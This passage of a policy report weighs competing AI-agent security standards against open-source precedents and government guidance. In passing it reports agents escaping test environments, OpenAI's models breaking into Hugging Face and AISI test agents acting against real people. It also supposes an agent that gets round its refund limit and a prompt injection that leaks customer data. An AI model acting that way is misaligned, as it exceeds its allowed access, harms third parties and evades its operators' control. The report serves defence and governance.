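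Even a buyer who could see the quality might choose too little of it, because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose a better sandbox costs the shop $1,000 a year and prevents $3,000 in expected losses, of which $2,500 would fall on customers whose data leaked. The shop would spend $1,000 to save itself $500, so it keeps the worse sandbox. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation can't improve on sponsors' choices when a standard is mildly attractive, but the simple version of their model includes only sponsors and users, so it leaves out the customers in this example.

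How the damage spreads depends on how systems fit together. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares three ways of defending a city with walls. If everyone works on one wall, the city's protection may depend on their total effort. If attackers come over the wall's lowest point, it depends only on whoever made the least effort. If there are several walls, one behind another, it depends only on the best wall.

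Security can depend on total effort, the weakest defence or the strongest one, and agent security includes all three cases. Finding flaws in shared sandbox code depends mostly on total effort. The security of a chain of agent, tool and bank is closer to that of its weakest member, because a thief can attack whichever company is careless with its tokens. When separate safeguards cover the same action, one can stop what another misses, as when the payment service refuses a large refund that the sandbox let through.

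In Varian's model, each party spends on security until spending a little more would cost it more than it gains. Suppose two companies each pay 1 per unit of security effort, but a failure would cost the first 10 and the second 2. If x units of effort reduce the chance of failure to e⁻ˣ, the first company will reduce its chance of failure to 10%, while the second will stop at 50%.

| How effort combines | Chance of success if each acts alone | Best joint result |
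|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 90%, with the first company doing all the work | 92% |
| Least effort | 50%, because the first has no reason to exceed the second | 83% |

The gap is much larger in the second row. Varian shows that when companies differ in this way, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since each newcomer might care even less about security. If all the companies have the same costs and benefits, the problem disappears, because they all want the same level of security, which is also the best level for the group. So a lenient standard does the most damage when careful and careless companies have to trust each other's systems.

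The security of a real chain depends on all its members, not only the weakest. If one system has a 2% chance of failing and the next has an independent 10% chance, the chain has an 11.8% chance of failing (1 − 0.98 × 0.90). Halving the first system's risk lowers this only to 10.9%, while halving the second's lowers it to 6.9%. A company with excellent security might therefore gain more by helping a weak supplier than by improving its own systems further.

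Varian finds that a rule of due care works better in the weakest-link case, with each party paying only if it did less than a stated minimum. Making companies pay for every failure doesn't fix the problem, he argues, because a company that is always compensated for its losses has little reason to be careful itself. A stated minimum also gives everyone a common level to aim for. Two rival standards could weaken that effect, because a company that did too little under one could argue that it had followed the other.

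### When a second standard helps

In Fischer and Lyon's model, a lenient rival can also do some good. In forestry, environmental groups and others created the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993, and the American industry's trade association set up a more flexible scheme a year later. Environmental groups called the industry scheme greenwashing, but it could also reach companies that would never have met the council's rules.

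To see which effect is larger, Fischer and Lyon model two competing labels. A campaign group sets one to maximize total improvement, and an industry sets the other to maximize profit. Firms differ in what improvement costs them, and each chooses the strict label, the lenient one or neither. The table shows the results when costs are spread evenly across firms. The last column shows each standard multiplied by the share of firms that meet it.

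| Labels available | Strict standard, and share of firms | Lenient standard, and share of firms | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group's only | 9.0, 15.6% | None | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | None | 2.16, 43.2% | 0.93 |
| Both | 9.0, 8.4% | 1.53, 42.3% | 1.40 |

Almost half of the strict label's firms switch to the lenient label, and the industry lowers its standard further because the strict label has already attracted the best performers. But about 35% of all firms join a scheme for the first time. When costs are evenly spread, the gains and losses cancel out exactly. Each firm that steps down from the strict standard offsets the improvement made by about five newcomers.

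The effect of a second label changes when costs are spread differently across firms. A second label helped when only a few firms could improve cheaply, because a single strict label then left out most of the industry. It did harm when most firms could have met the strict standard at a reasonable cost. In some of these cases, the campaign group weakened its own rules to compete, and total improvement then always fell. Fischer and Lyon suggest that competing labels may be useful in a young industry and that merging them later may work better.

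Agent security is young, so a lenient checklist might now bring in many small companies that would otherwise do nothing. The comparison with pollution isn't exact, though. Every firm that cuts its pollution helps a little, but a thief can still get in through a half-secured company in a payment chain. In the model, firms also keep their promises and buyers understand both labels perfectly. A second label would probably do worse if either assumption failed.

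One body could get some of the same benefit by offering several levels, such as silver and gold. Fischer and Lyon (2019) find in *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* that a body without rivals prefers a single pass mark when enough producers can achieve quality cheaply. Several levels may be better when few producers can. For agents, a basic level could require a sandbox and short-lived tokens, and a higher level could add independent testing.

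Competition can also speed up standards bodies. Van Wegberg (2003) argues that rival coalitions may harm compatibility but reduce the delays caused by bargaining inside a single body. A company is harder to stall if it can take its proposal elsewhere. Rivals can also try different designs, which is useful while nobody knows whether a person or a second model should approve an agent's requests.

Using different safeguards gives extra protection when an attacker has to defeat two in a row. If one fails 2% of the time and the other 10%, and they fail independently, both fail 0.2% of the time. If they share a flaw, the joint failure rate could rise to 2%. A company that runs one vendor's sandbox inside another's might benefit from their differences, provided both can run at once.

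### Signs of a harmful split

These models point to a few things that an outsider could check. None is decisive alone.

| What to check | Harmless variety | Harmful split |
|---|---|---|
| Must both sides of a connection use the same rule? | No, each company applies it internally | Yes, and products refuse each other's credentials or records |
| Is there a converter? | Yes, someone maintains it and it keeps the security details | No, or it drops details such as who approved a payment |
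| Can buyers compare the rules? | Both sets of products take the same published tests | Each body uses its own tests or publishes only a badge |
| Where do the lenient rule's users come from? | Mostly companies that followed no rule before | Mostly companies that used to meet the strict rule |
| Who bears the losses? | Mainly the company that chose the rule | Customers or business partners who had no say |

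The first two checks concern incompatibility, and a split can fail both and still be safe. For example, two payment systems might be well protected but unable to exchange tokens. That would be a nuisance, like having to list the same software's components in two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX.

The other three concern weakness and are harder to check. Where a lenient rule's users came from may be the most informative, because lists of certified products are often public and anyone can compare this year's with last year's. A supplier that moves from the strict list to the lenient one may have failed a test, found the strict rule too expensive or decided that its customers didn't know the difference. The pattern across many suppliers would matter more than any single move. On Fischer and Lyon's figures, a lenient rule would do about as much good as harm if it drew five newcomers for each supplier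 that stepped down from the strict rule, but a lenient rule for agents that handle other companies' money would need a higher ratio.

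## What happened to earlier open-source security bodies and formats?

The main groups working on open-source security merged in 2020, about a year after the newest of them formed. Two competing formats for listing software components are still in use. In AI, two groups with different members formed in 2023 and soon began to overlap. These splits seem to have caused duplicated work more often than insecure rules. Some of the shared standards spread widely, but there is little evidence that they prevent attacks.

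### Heartbleed and the rescue of OpenSSL

OpenSSL is an open-source library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers steal passwords and private keys remotely, became public on 7 April 2014. It affected an estimated 24–55% of popular encrypted websites. Walden (2020) reports in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* that OpenSSL had no full-time developers, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had almost 1,500 open issues.

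The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) 17 days later to pay for neglected projects that the whole industry relied on. The Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response* (2014) lists Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft among the founding backers. The initiative soon had $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*. It first chose to fund OpenSSL, the remote-login tool OpenSSH and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks in step. OpenSSL got two full-time developers and a code audit.

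The developers of the OpenBSD operating system copied OpenSSL's code and made their own version, LibreSSL, instead of repairing the original. Google made another version, BoringSSL, for Android and Chrome, while also paying into the CII. These splits did little harm to compatibility because all three libraries use the same encryption protocol, so a browser using one can talk to a server using another. Agent sandboxes could similarly split without much harm to compatibility.

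The repair of OpenSSL went well. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many code changes a month, had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, and had made the code much less complex. But the large code changes began only in February 2015, because the team spent the first ten months recruiting people and agreeing on policies.

People reported 66 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL in the roughly 16 years before Heartbleed and 110 in the five years after it. The increase could make OpenSSL look as if it was getting worse, but Walden concludes that a low count may only mean that nobody is looking. Similarly, if SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's incident-reporting scheme, works, the number of known agent incidents will probably rise at first.

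It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the CII. Donations paid for two more developers, and the publicity alone would have attracted some help. Walden studied only one project, so we can't compare it with a similar library that had no funding. Still, the project had almost no money before 2014 and could hardly have hired a team without funding from the companies that depended on it.

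### Three groups become one foundation

By 2020, at least three groups were working on the security of open-source software in general: the CII, the Open Source Security Coalition and the Joint Open Source Software Initiative. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had started the coalition in 2019, and Google and others had founded the initiative. In less than a year, the coalition had gained 21 founding members, including Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the security firm Trail of Bits, according to GitHub. Google and Microsoft were also supporting the CII.

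The groups merged into the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), under the Linux Foundation, in August 2020. Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* (2021) explains that a single effort would make progress easier. LinuxSecurity's *Linux Foundation Addresses Open Source Security* reports that a Linux Foundation vice president similarly expected the merger to reduce duplicated work.

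The merger kept much of the groups' work. The coalition had working groups on reporting vulnerabilities, identifying threats, best practices and security tools, and all four subjects were among the six that OpenSSF's working groups covered in November 2020. The working group on a fifth, securing critical projects, continued the CII's purpose, and the CII's badge for well-run projects also moved to OpenSSF.

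This merger was probably easy partly because the three groups had published advice and tools, and no company had built products that worked only with one group's rules. It probably also helped that many of the same companies paid for the groups, and that none of them earned money by keeping its work separate. The Open Secure AI Alliance and CoSAI also share members and mostly produce tools and guidance, so they could merge or divide their work on similar terms. A merger would become harder if customers began to demand one group's certificate.

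OpenSSF has since kept a wide range of rivals together. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 117 member organisations, and the governing board includes people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Huawei. OpenSSF's budget for technical work is small by those companies' standards. In 2025, its technical council gave 14 initiatives a total of $663,248, up from $100,000 for five the year before.

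### A badge and an automatic score

OpenSSF inherited the Best Practices Badge from the CII. Maintainers answer questions about how they develop their software, and their project can earn a passing, silver or gold badge. According to OpenSSF's *11525 Projects*, 11,525 projects had entered the scheme, but only about a tenth of those that start reach the passing level. Entrants include widely used software such as the Linux kernel, so the badge matters more than its share of all projects suggests.

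Since February 2026, projects have also been able to use the badge site to show that they meet the Open Source Project Security Baseline, a checklist with three levels that are stricter for more mature projects. Dozens of projects reached the baseline during a campaign that spring, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026).

A badge depends on maintainers who have the time to apply for one. Scorecard, which OpenSSF launched in November 2020, avoids this by inspecting a project's public code repository automatically. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022) describes 18 checks, each scored from 0 to 10. They cover such things as whether someone reviews each change and whether the project has a security policy. The total is an average that gives risky failings more weight:

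total = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where s is the score on each check and w is its weight, from 2.5 for low risk to 10 for critical risk. Suppose a tool applied only two checks, code review with a weight of 7.5 and a licence with a weight of 2.5. A project with full review and no licence would score 7.5, while one with a licence and no review would score 2.5.

Automatic scoring covers far more projects than the badge. A 2022 data set held scores for 767,389 packages from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, and 191,158 from PyPI, its Python equivalent. But a project can have a score without following the practices. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) reports that about three-quarters of npm packages scored zero for code review, and 86% scored zero for protecting their main code from unapproved changes.

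The program can also score a project incorrectly. Earlier versions gave projects with no automated workflows full marks for workflow safety. An automatic score for agent sandboxes could make the same mistake by giving a product full marks for network rules that the underlying machine doesn't enforce.

### Whether better scores go with fewer vulnerabilities

The first large study, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022), compared Scorecard scores with reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages. Contrary to what OpenSSF would have hoped, each extra point was associated with about half a vulnerability more. The link was weak, with scores explaining only about 4% of the variation between packages.

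The likely reason is that the packages were popular, averaging 72 million downloads. Widely used software attracts both better maintenance and more people looking for flaws. OpenSSL's history fits this explanation.

Zahan and Williams studied the question again using 146,951 npm packages. They also counted flaws in each package's dependencies, and accounted for the package's age, size, popularity and number of contributors. This time, packages with higher scores had fewer known vulnerabilities. The result held when they compared packages with above-average scores to otherwise similar packages with below-average scores.

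The results for speed were less clear. Packages with high scores generally updated their components sooner, but in the matched comparison they appeared to take about 75 days longer to replace components with known flaws. High-scoring projects were faster if they were large, newer and had many contributors, and slower if they were small and older. Zahan and Williams suggest that the practices add work that small projects struggle to absorb. If so, a long checklist for agents could slow down the three-person shop while helping a bank.

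Even the positive result doesn't prove that following the practices makes code safer. A careful maintainer may both review changes and write better code, and data on a project's age or size wouldn't reveal that. Scorecard also checks for unfixed vulnerabilities, so part of the total score's link to safer code could come from how the score is calculated. In the matched comparison, code review was associated with more known vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed.

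The newer study provides better evidence because it is about 60 times larger and accounts for package popularity. It moderately supports the view that a shared checklist helps. It can't show whether one checklist works better than two competing ones, because the same tool scored all the packages.

### SLSA and the difficulty of higher levels

An attacker can leave a project's source code alone and tamper with the system that turns it into a finished program. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which companies developed together in 2021, is meant to make this harder. It has three levels for how a project builds its software:

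- At level 1, the project publishes provenance, a record of how and from what it built the program.
- At level 2, a hosted build service produces the program and signs the record, so that users can check who issued it.
- At level 3, the service also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing keys away from the project's own build steps.

SLSA originally had a fourth level and covered source code too, including a rule that two trusted people review each change. Version 1.0, released in April 2023, covered only the build process and left the other subjects for later.

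Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues (2024) show in *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* why projects found SLSA hard to adopt. They sorted 1,523 GitHub discussions by topic, and 901 were on topics they grouped under complex implementation. Users struggled to generate the records, fit the tools into their build systems and understand the terms. The review rule was another obstacle, and a project with one maintainer can't meet it alone. In a separate survey they cite, more than half the respondents found some practices difficult, such as building software without fetching anything from outside.

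SLSA had no direct rival when it narrowed its scope. The economic case against competing standards is that suppliers move to the easier one, but a single standard can also become less demanding because too few people can meet it. Narrowing SLSA may have been sensible, since a strict rule that hardly anyone follows protects few users. SLSA reached OpenSSF's highest project maturity stage in March 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026). That status recognises how well established the project is and doesn't measure how many attacks it has prevented.

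### Sigstore and the power of defaults

A digital signature lets users check who published a program and whether anyone has changed it since. Developers traditionally had to create a signing key and keep it safe for years. With Sigstore, the developer or build service instead logs in with an existing account, such as one from GitHub or Google, and receives a certificate that soon expires. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in its first 13 months.

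Its use kept growing. The number of different identities in its public log rose from 5–6 million a month in January 2025 to 14–15 million in September. These figures count logins and signatures, so one busy project can contribute many. The share of packages or uploads with signed records is a better measure of use.

| Where | Share with records signed through Sigstore | What makes signing more or less common |
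|---|---|---|
| npm, popular packages | 51.4% of packages | Build services can sign automatically |
| npm, randomly chosen packages | 25.9% of packages | The same tools, but fewer projects use them |
| PyPI, all uploads in 2025 | 17% of uploads | Signing is on by default in one common publishing method |
| RubyGems, the Ruby library | 5.9% of releases | Support is optional |
| Maven Central, the main Java library | 0.1% of releases | The library already requires an older kind of signature |

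The PyPI figure comes from PyPI (2025), and the others come from Santos-Grueiro (2026), *A Difference Without a Distinction*. The samples for the other libraries include only packages that release new versions regularly, so the shares across all packages are probably lower.

Defaults help explain the pattern. PyPI users who publish through the standard GitHub tool sign their uploads automatically. Java developers have little reason to add a second signature when their library already requires one. An agent standard would probably spread the same way, more through the default settings in Codex, Claude Code or OpenShell than through a document that companies have to read and apply.

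Signing has also spread to AI models across the supposed divide between open and closed companies. NVIDIA uses OpenSSF's specification to sign models in its catalogue, and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, signs models with Sigstore. According to OpenSSF, CoSAI recommends the approach as a first step towards securing the supply of models. OpenSSF's AI group wanted frontier labs to sign the models they release openly in 2026, which didn't require the labs to release their other models.

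### What the signatures would have stopped

On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a program that many websites use to exchange data, and published two malicious versions. The project normally released axios through an automated service that recorded each version's origin. The attacker's versions lacked that record, so a tool that compared them with earlier versions could have detected the difference.

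pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, has such a tool, an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one had. Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials. It flagged 17, all from the five attacks in which the package had published such evidence before, because without an earlier record the rule had nothing to compare.

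The attackers could have bypassed the rule in 15 of those 17 cases by adding evidence of their own. Much of the rule's success therefore depends on attackers not expecting it. In a wider survey of attacks on npm, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had earlier evidence, although this share depends heavily on which attack campaigns the count includes.

Waiting one day before installing any new release is much simpler and would have worked better. It would have kept out 36 of the 41, because the malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. The wait works only if someone else notices the attack first, so it would protect fewer people if everyone adopted it.

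The rule also blocks legitimate software. It stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages from installing, and 14 of those failures came from one release, version 6.3.1 of a tool called semver. That release was a security fix for users of an older version, and it lacked the usual record because a maintainer had published it by hand. Hundreds of projects that use the rule now make an exception for that release.

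Signing is still useful. It can show that a program came from the expected build service, and it removes long-lived keys that attackers could steal. Half of npm's popular packages have signed records, but that doesn't mean users are half as likely to install malicious software. Most users don't check the records, and a signature shows where something came from, not whether it is safe. The same will be true of signed models and signed agent policies.

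### Akrites and the return of duplicated work

Security groups continued to overlap after OpenSSF was formed. AI tools have made flaws much easier to find, and in 2026 several companies and groups were sending reports to the same volunteer maintainers. The Linux Foundation describes organisations that worked separately on the same problems, released conflicting fixes and overwhelmed maintainers with duplicate reports. Varun Badhwar, head of the security company Endor Labs, said developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months.

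Akrites, which the Linux Foundation announced in June 2026, tries to bring this work into one place. Its members share a security response team and follow one process for reporting flaws confidentially. They send fixes back to the original project, and if an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites maintains it. Members then help operators of critical services install the fix before attackers can use the flaw.

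According to InfoQ (2026), OpenSSF writes standards and makes tools, while Akrites coordinates repairs. Akrites uses existing formats for identifying flaws and rating their severity, so a company that already handles reports in those formats doesn't need to learn a new system.

The membership is the most relevant part for agent security. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined NVIDIA, Microsoft and Red Hat as members only a month before the argument over open weights and the launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance. They all run software that includes the same open-source components, so a flaw in one component threatens all of them, and repairing it gives none of them an advantage.

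It is too early to measure what Akrites has achieved. Pat Opet of JPMorganChase has proposed a good test, which is to count the real systems that have installed a fix rather than the fixes developers have published. The CII's record suggests allowing at least a year before expecting much.

### Two formats for one list of components

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. If the online shop had such a list, it could check within minutes whether its checkout used one of the malicious versions of axios. Suppliers usually write the list in one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX.

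SPDX began at the Linux Foundation in 2010, mainly to help companies track open-source licences. CycloneDX appeared in 2017 and was developed at OWASP, a nonprofit software security group, as a way to find components with known flaws. Each format later added much of what the other could do. By then, both had users, tools and a community of developers, so neither side had much reason to give up its format.

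Formal recognition didn't settle the competition either, because both formats received it. SPDX became an ISO standard in 2021, and CycloneDX became a standard of Ecma International, another established standards body, in 2024. OWASP was a founding member of OpenSSF, so the organisations behind the two formats worked together on other matters while the formats competed.

The US government helped both to survive. After President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity, the Commerce Department published the minimum that a bill of materials should contain. It asked for seven pieces of information:

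- the supplier's name
- the component's name
- its version
- any other unique identifier
- how it depends on other components
- who wrote the list
- when they wrote it

The government specified the content but let suppliers provide it in SPDX, CycloneDX or SWID, a format that companies mainly use to identify installed software.

Converting a simple list between the two main formats works reasonably well, because the supplier, name and version of axios mean the same thing in each. More detailed information is harder to convert. SPDX has many ways to describe how two components are related, so it can record that a program uses a component only for testing. CycloneDX records dependencies more simply, and a poorly written converter could list the testing tool as an ordinary part of the product. The shop might then waste time on a flaw in a tool that its customers never use.

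A common format also can't correct an inaccurate list, so two tools that disagree about which components a program contains will still disagree when they use the same format. A missing component is more dangerous than an awkward conversion, because the shop would wrongly conclude that a flaw in that component didn't affect it.

Having two formats mainly burdens toolmakers, whose tools have to read and write both. OpenSSF supports Bomctl, a tool that handles either format, and the defence company Lockheed Martin uses it. Economists would expect roughly this outcome when a converter is fairly cheap and neither side wants to switch.

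SAFE and other incident-reporting schemes could follow this example by keeping separate forms but agreeing on a few fields, such as which agent acted, whose authority it used and which control failed. They would also need to test whether two people examining the same incident fill in those fields the same way.

### The rival AI groups of 2023

The closest precedent for the Open Secure AI Alliance is the AI Alliance. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023, five months after the Frontier Model Forum began, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* lists supporters such as AMD, Intel, Oracle, Hugging Face and several universities. Neither Amazon nor any of the forum's four founders took part.

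The AI Alliance argued for open development and planned to create evaluation standards, publish a list of vetted safety tools and help the public understand AI. The forum focused on the risks of the most capable models. Both wanted better ways to test models, but neither set out to write a protocol that the other's products would have to support.

The two groups don't seem to have produced conflicting rules. The forum has mostly published guidance on managing severe risks and helped its members exchange information, while the AI Alliance has worked on open data, software and evaluation tools. Their work looks more complementary than competitive. It gives little evidence about whether a split is harmless, because voluntary guidance is unlikely to make companies' products incompatible.

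The membership didn't stay divided for long. By the end of 2024, Meta had joined the forum, and IBM and Intel had helped the labs found CoSAI. A company's position also depended on the subject. Meta advocated openness in 2023 but required the largest companies to get its permission before using its Llama 2 model.

The camps had changed again by 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had stayed out of the AI Alliance, joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, but Meta didn't. IBM, Intel and Hugging Face supported both. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic joined neither, so their absence in 2026 looks less like an accident of timing. It may reflect a lasting reluctance to join groups that campaign for open models, even if the three companies are willing to work with those groups' members elsewhere.

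Membership is a poor measure of what the groups achieved, though. ITPro warned at the time that law and competition would affect AI companies' openness more than such partnerships would. Nobody appears to have measured whether either group made AI systems safer, so this precedent is more useful for understanding how companies form coalitions than how coalitions affect security.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

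The earlier bodies had an easier task because they looked after code that all their members used. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could compete over cloud services and still want the same fixes to OpenSSL. Only some parts of agent security involve shared code like this.

| Subject | Do rivals depend on the same thing? | Closest precedent | How good is the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source code inside sandboxes and MCP tools | Yes | The CII and Akrites | Good |
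| Formats for policies and incident reports | Only when they exchange them | SPDX and CycloneDX | Fairly good, if the meaning survives conversion |
| Records of failures inside a lab | No, the lab holds them | The Frontier Model Forum | Weak |
| Whether to release a model's weights | No, companies disagree about the goal | None of the three | Poor |

Claude Code and Codex both use the open-source tool bubblewrap for their sandboxes on Linux. A serious flaw in it would threaten users of both, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have the same reason to pay for a repair as OpenSSL's users had in 2014. They have no such shared interest in the weights of Claude or GPT, because each lab earns money by keeping its own private.

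The dispute over releasing models is also harder to settle with better engineering. People who argued about OpenSSL agreed that it should be secure and disagreed about whether to repair or replace it. NVIDIA and Anthropic disagree about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Engineers can write a converter between two formats, but that wouldn't settle whether a developer should publish a model that others could misuse. Open-source developers have had similar arguments about publishing hacking tools and details of unpatched flaws, though those arguments rarely put a company's main product at stake.

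Another difference is who was to blame. The companies that paid for the CII were mostly potential victims of Heartbleed, and the CII never had to ask its members for evidence against themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, the most useful records belonged to OpenAI, whose own models had carried out the break-in.

A dispute about weights doesn't have to spread to everything else. Akrites is the best evidence, since companies on both sides of the dispute joined it. OWASP and the Linux Foundation also worked together in OpenSSF without agreeing on a single format. But these examples show only that companies can cooperate on other work despite a disagreement, as long as they want to. If a group made support for open weights a condition of joining its security work, or a lab refused to help repair tools because its rivals' open models used them, the record of earlier bodies would be a much less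 reliable guide.

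## Can governments, buyers and coordination groups hold a common baseline?

A common baseline for agent security looks achievable, but in late 2026 it consists mostly of voluntary advice. American and Australian agencies recommend similar safeguards for testing agents, and Britain plans to develop best practice with the labs. Laws in the EU and California bind companies but don't require a particular sandbox or token. Buyers could make the advice binding by writing it into their contracts. A group called MOSAIC is trying to reconcile the many lists of guidance.

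### What American agencies recommend

None of NIST's work on agents is binding. Its AI testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In February 2026, the centre launched a programme that NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says is meant to help agents act securely for their users and work with one another. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three parts: industry-led standards, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST therefore seems more likely to support protocols such as MCP than to write a competing one.

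NIST's identity work is similarly cautious. According to the law firm Pillsbury, one project is examining how existing identity standards can apply to agents, and it may lead to a working demonstration. NIST has since begun a series of posts on agent identity, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The IETF drafts that connect SPIFFE and OAuth also reuse existing mechanisms, so the two efforts should be fairly easy to reconcile.

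NIST's control overlays, which are tailored lists of security controls, are moving more slowly. NIST had hoped to publish the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but a year later it had only an outline. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including the two for agents and one for AI developers. Organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they like, so a company could claim to use an overlay while leaving out the control it most needs.

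On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. A shared vocabulary makes two standards much easier to compare.

The most concrete American advice came after the summer's escapes from test environments. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, running it on single-use infrastructure, limiting its network access to approved addresses where possible, and routing any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise engineers to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently.

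Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. METR's president had told Congress earlier that month that frontier companies did almost exactly that, because their tests produce too much data for people to read. The agencies want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project, and they encourage labs to work with independent auditors.

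OpenShell and Codex already block unapproved addresses by default, so the network advice favours neither. Most of the practices also apply before a model's release, when an open-weight developer controls its model as fully as a closed lab does. Even the advice to watch for unauthorised copies of the weights makes sense for a developer that plans to publish them later.

### One event, two definitions of an incident

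The American agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules. Actions caused by a prompt injection don't count, because the attacker gave the instruction. The SAFE draft instead defines incidents by their effect on other people's systems and data.

The break-in at Hugging Face fits both definitions, but other incidents can fit only one. Suppose hidden text in an email makes the online shop's agent send the customer list to a thief. A SAFE member would have to report this because it breaches confidential information, but it isn't a control incident under the American definition. Now suppose the agent, unprompted, gets around its refund limit and pays out $10,000 of the shop's money. The American definition would probably cover this, since NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised payments as an example. The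 payout might not meet SAFE's main criteria, because the agent didn't enter anyone else's system or leak anything.

Both definitions are defensible. The agencies wanted to separate agents that exceed their instructions from ordinary cyberattacks, which existing rules already cover. But comparing totals from the two schemes could mislead readers about which agents were more dangerous. Both schemes could avoid this by using separate fields to record who gave the instruction and what harm followed.

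### Britain and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced its plan on 12 October, after the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with industry to develop practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

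The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) would have little power to hold developers to a common baseline. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't legally compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. AISI needs the developer's help to test any model before release, whether open or closed, but once an open-weight model is released, AISI can download and test it without asking.

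In August, AISI disclosed a containment failure of its own, in which agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access to give them the same tools as a real attacker. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. By 1 October, it could resume most of its work.

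The incident shows why a strict network rule is hard to write. A test without internet access is safer but may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. The American agencies allow for this by recommending a strict list of addresses only "where possible", but a careless tester could use that phrase to justify skipping the list.

Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It advises testers to work out how an agent might misuse its tools, give it short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. Anthropic's test environments failed this way when their instructions described a simulation but their network was real.

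The Australian guidance is for people who test agents' cyber abilities or prepare agents for cyber defence. It excludes agents in everyday production, so the shop's refund agent falls under the broader guidance that Australia and its partners published earlier in 2026. Most companies that use agents have to work from less specific guidance like this, because the newest and most detailed government advice mainly addresses the labs' tests.

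### The laws that do bind

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Coverage depends on computing power and revenue, so publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt its developer. The law doesn't specify how to secure an agent's tools. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

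The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers more ordinary products, including software that companies outside the EU sell there. Manufacturers must provide secure default settings, protect products from unauthorised access, keep a list of components and supply security updates. Under the Act's original timetable, most of these duties begin in December 2027. From September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, compared with four business days in the SAFE draft.

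The Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines. But a company that builds open-source code into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product. OpenAI's Codex harness is open source, but the company uses it to sell access to its models, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

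A hosted agent that the shop uses only through a browser may fall outside the Act, which mainly covers software that customers install and the online services that software needs to work. Other EU rules cover some cloud companies. Whether an agent is installed or hosted could therefore matter more for its security than whether it is open or closed.

The EU's AI Act regulates both models and their uses. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack, even if it publishes the weights. Developers of open-source models below that threshold are exempt from some documentation requirements, but only if the licence is truly open. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 might not qualify, because larger sellers need a separate agreement.

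Some uses bring further duties. An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk, so it would need logs, human oversight and protection against tampering once the high-risk rules take effect. The shop's refund agent probably wouldn't be high-risk.

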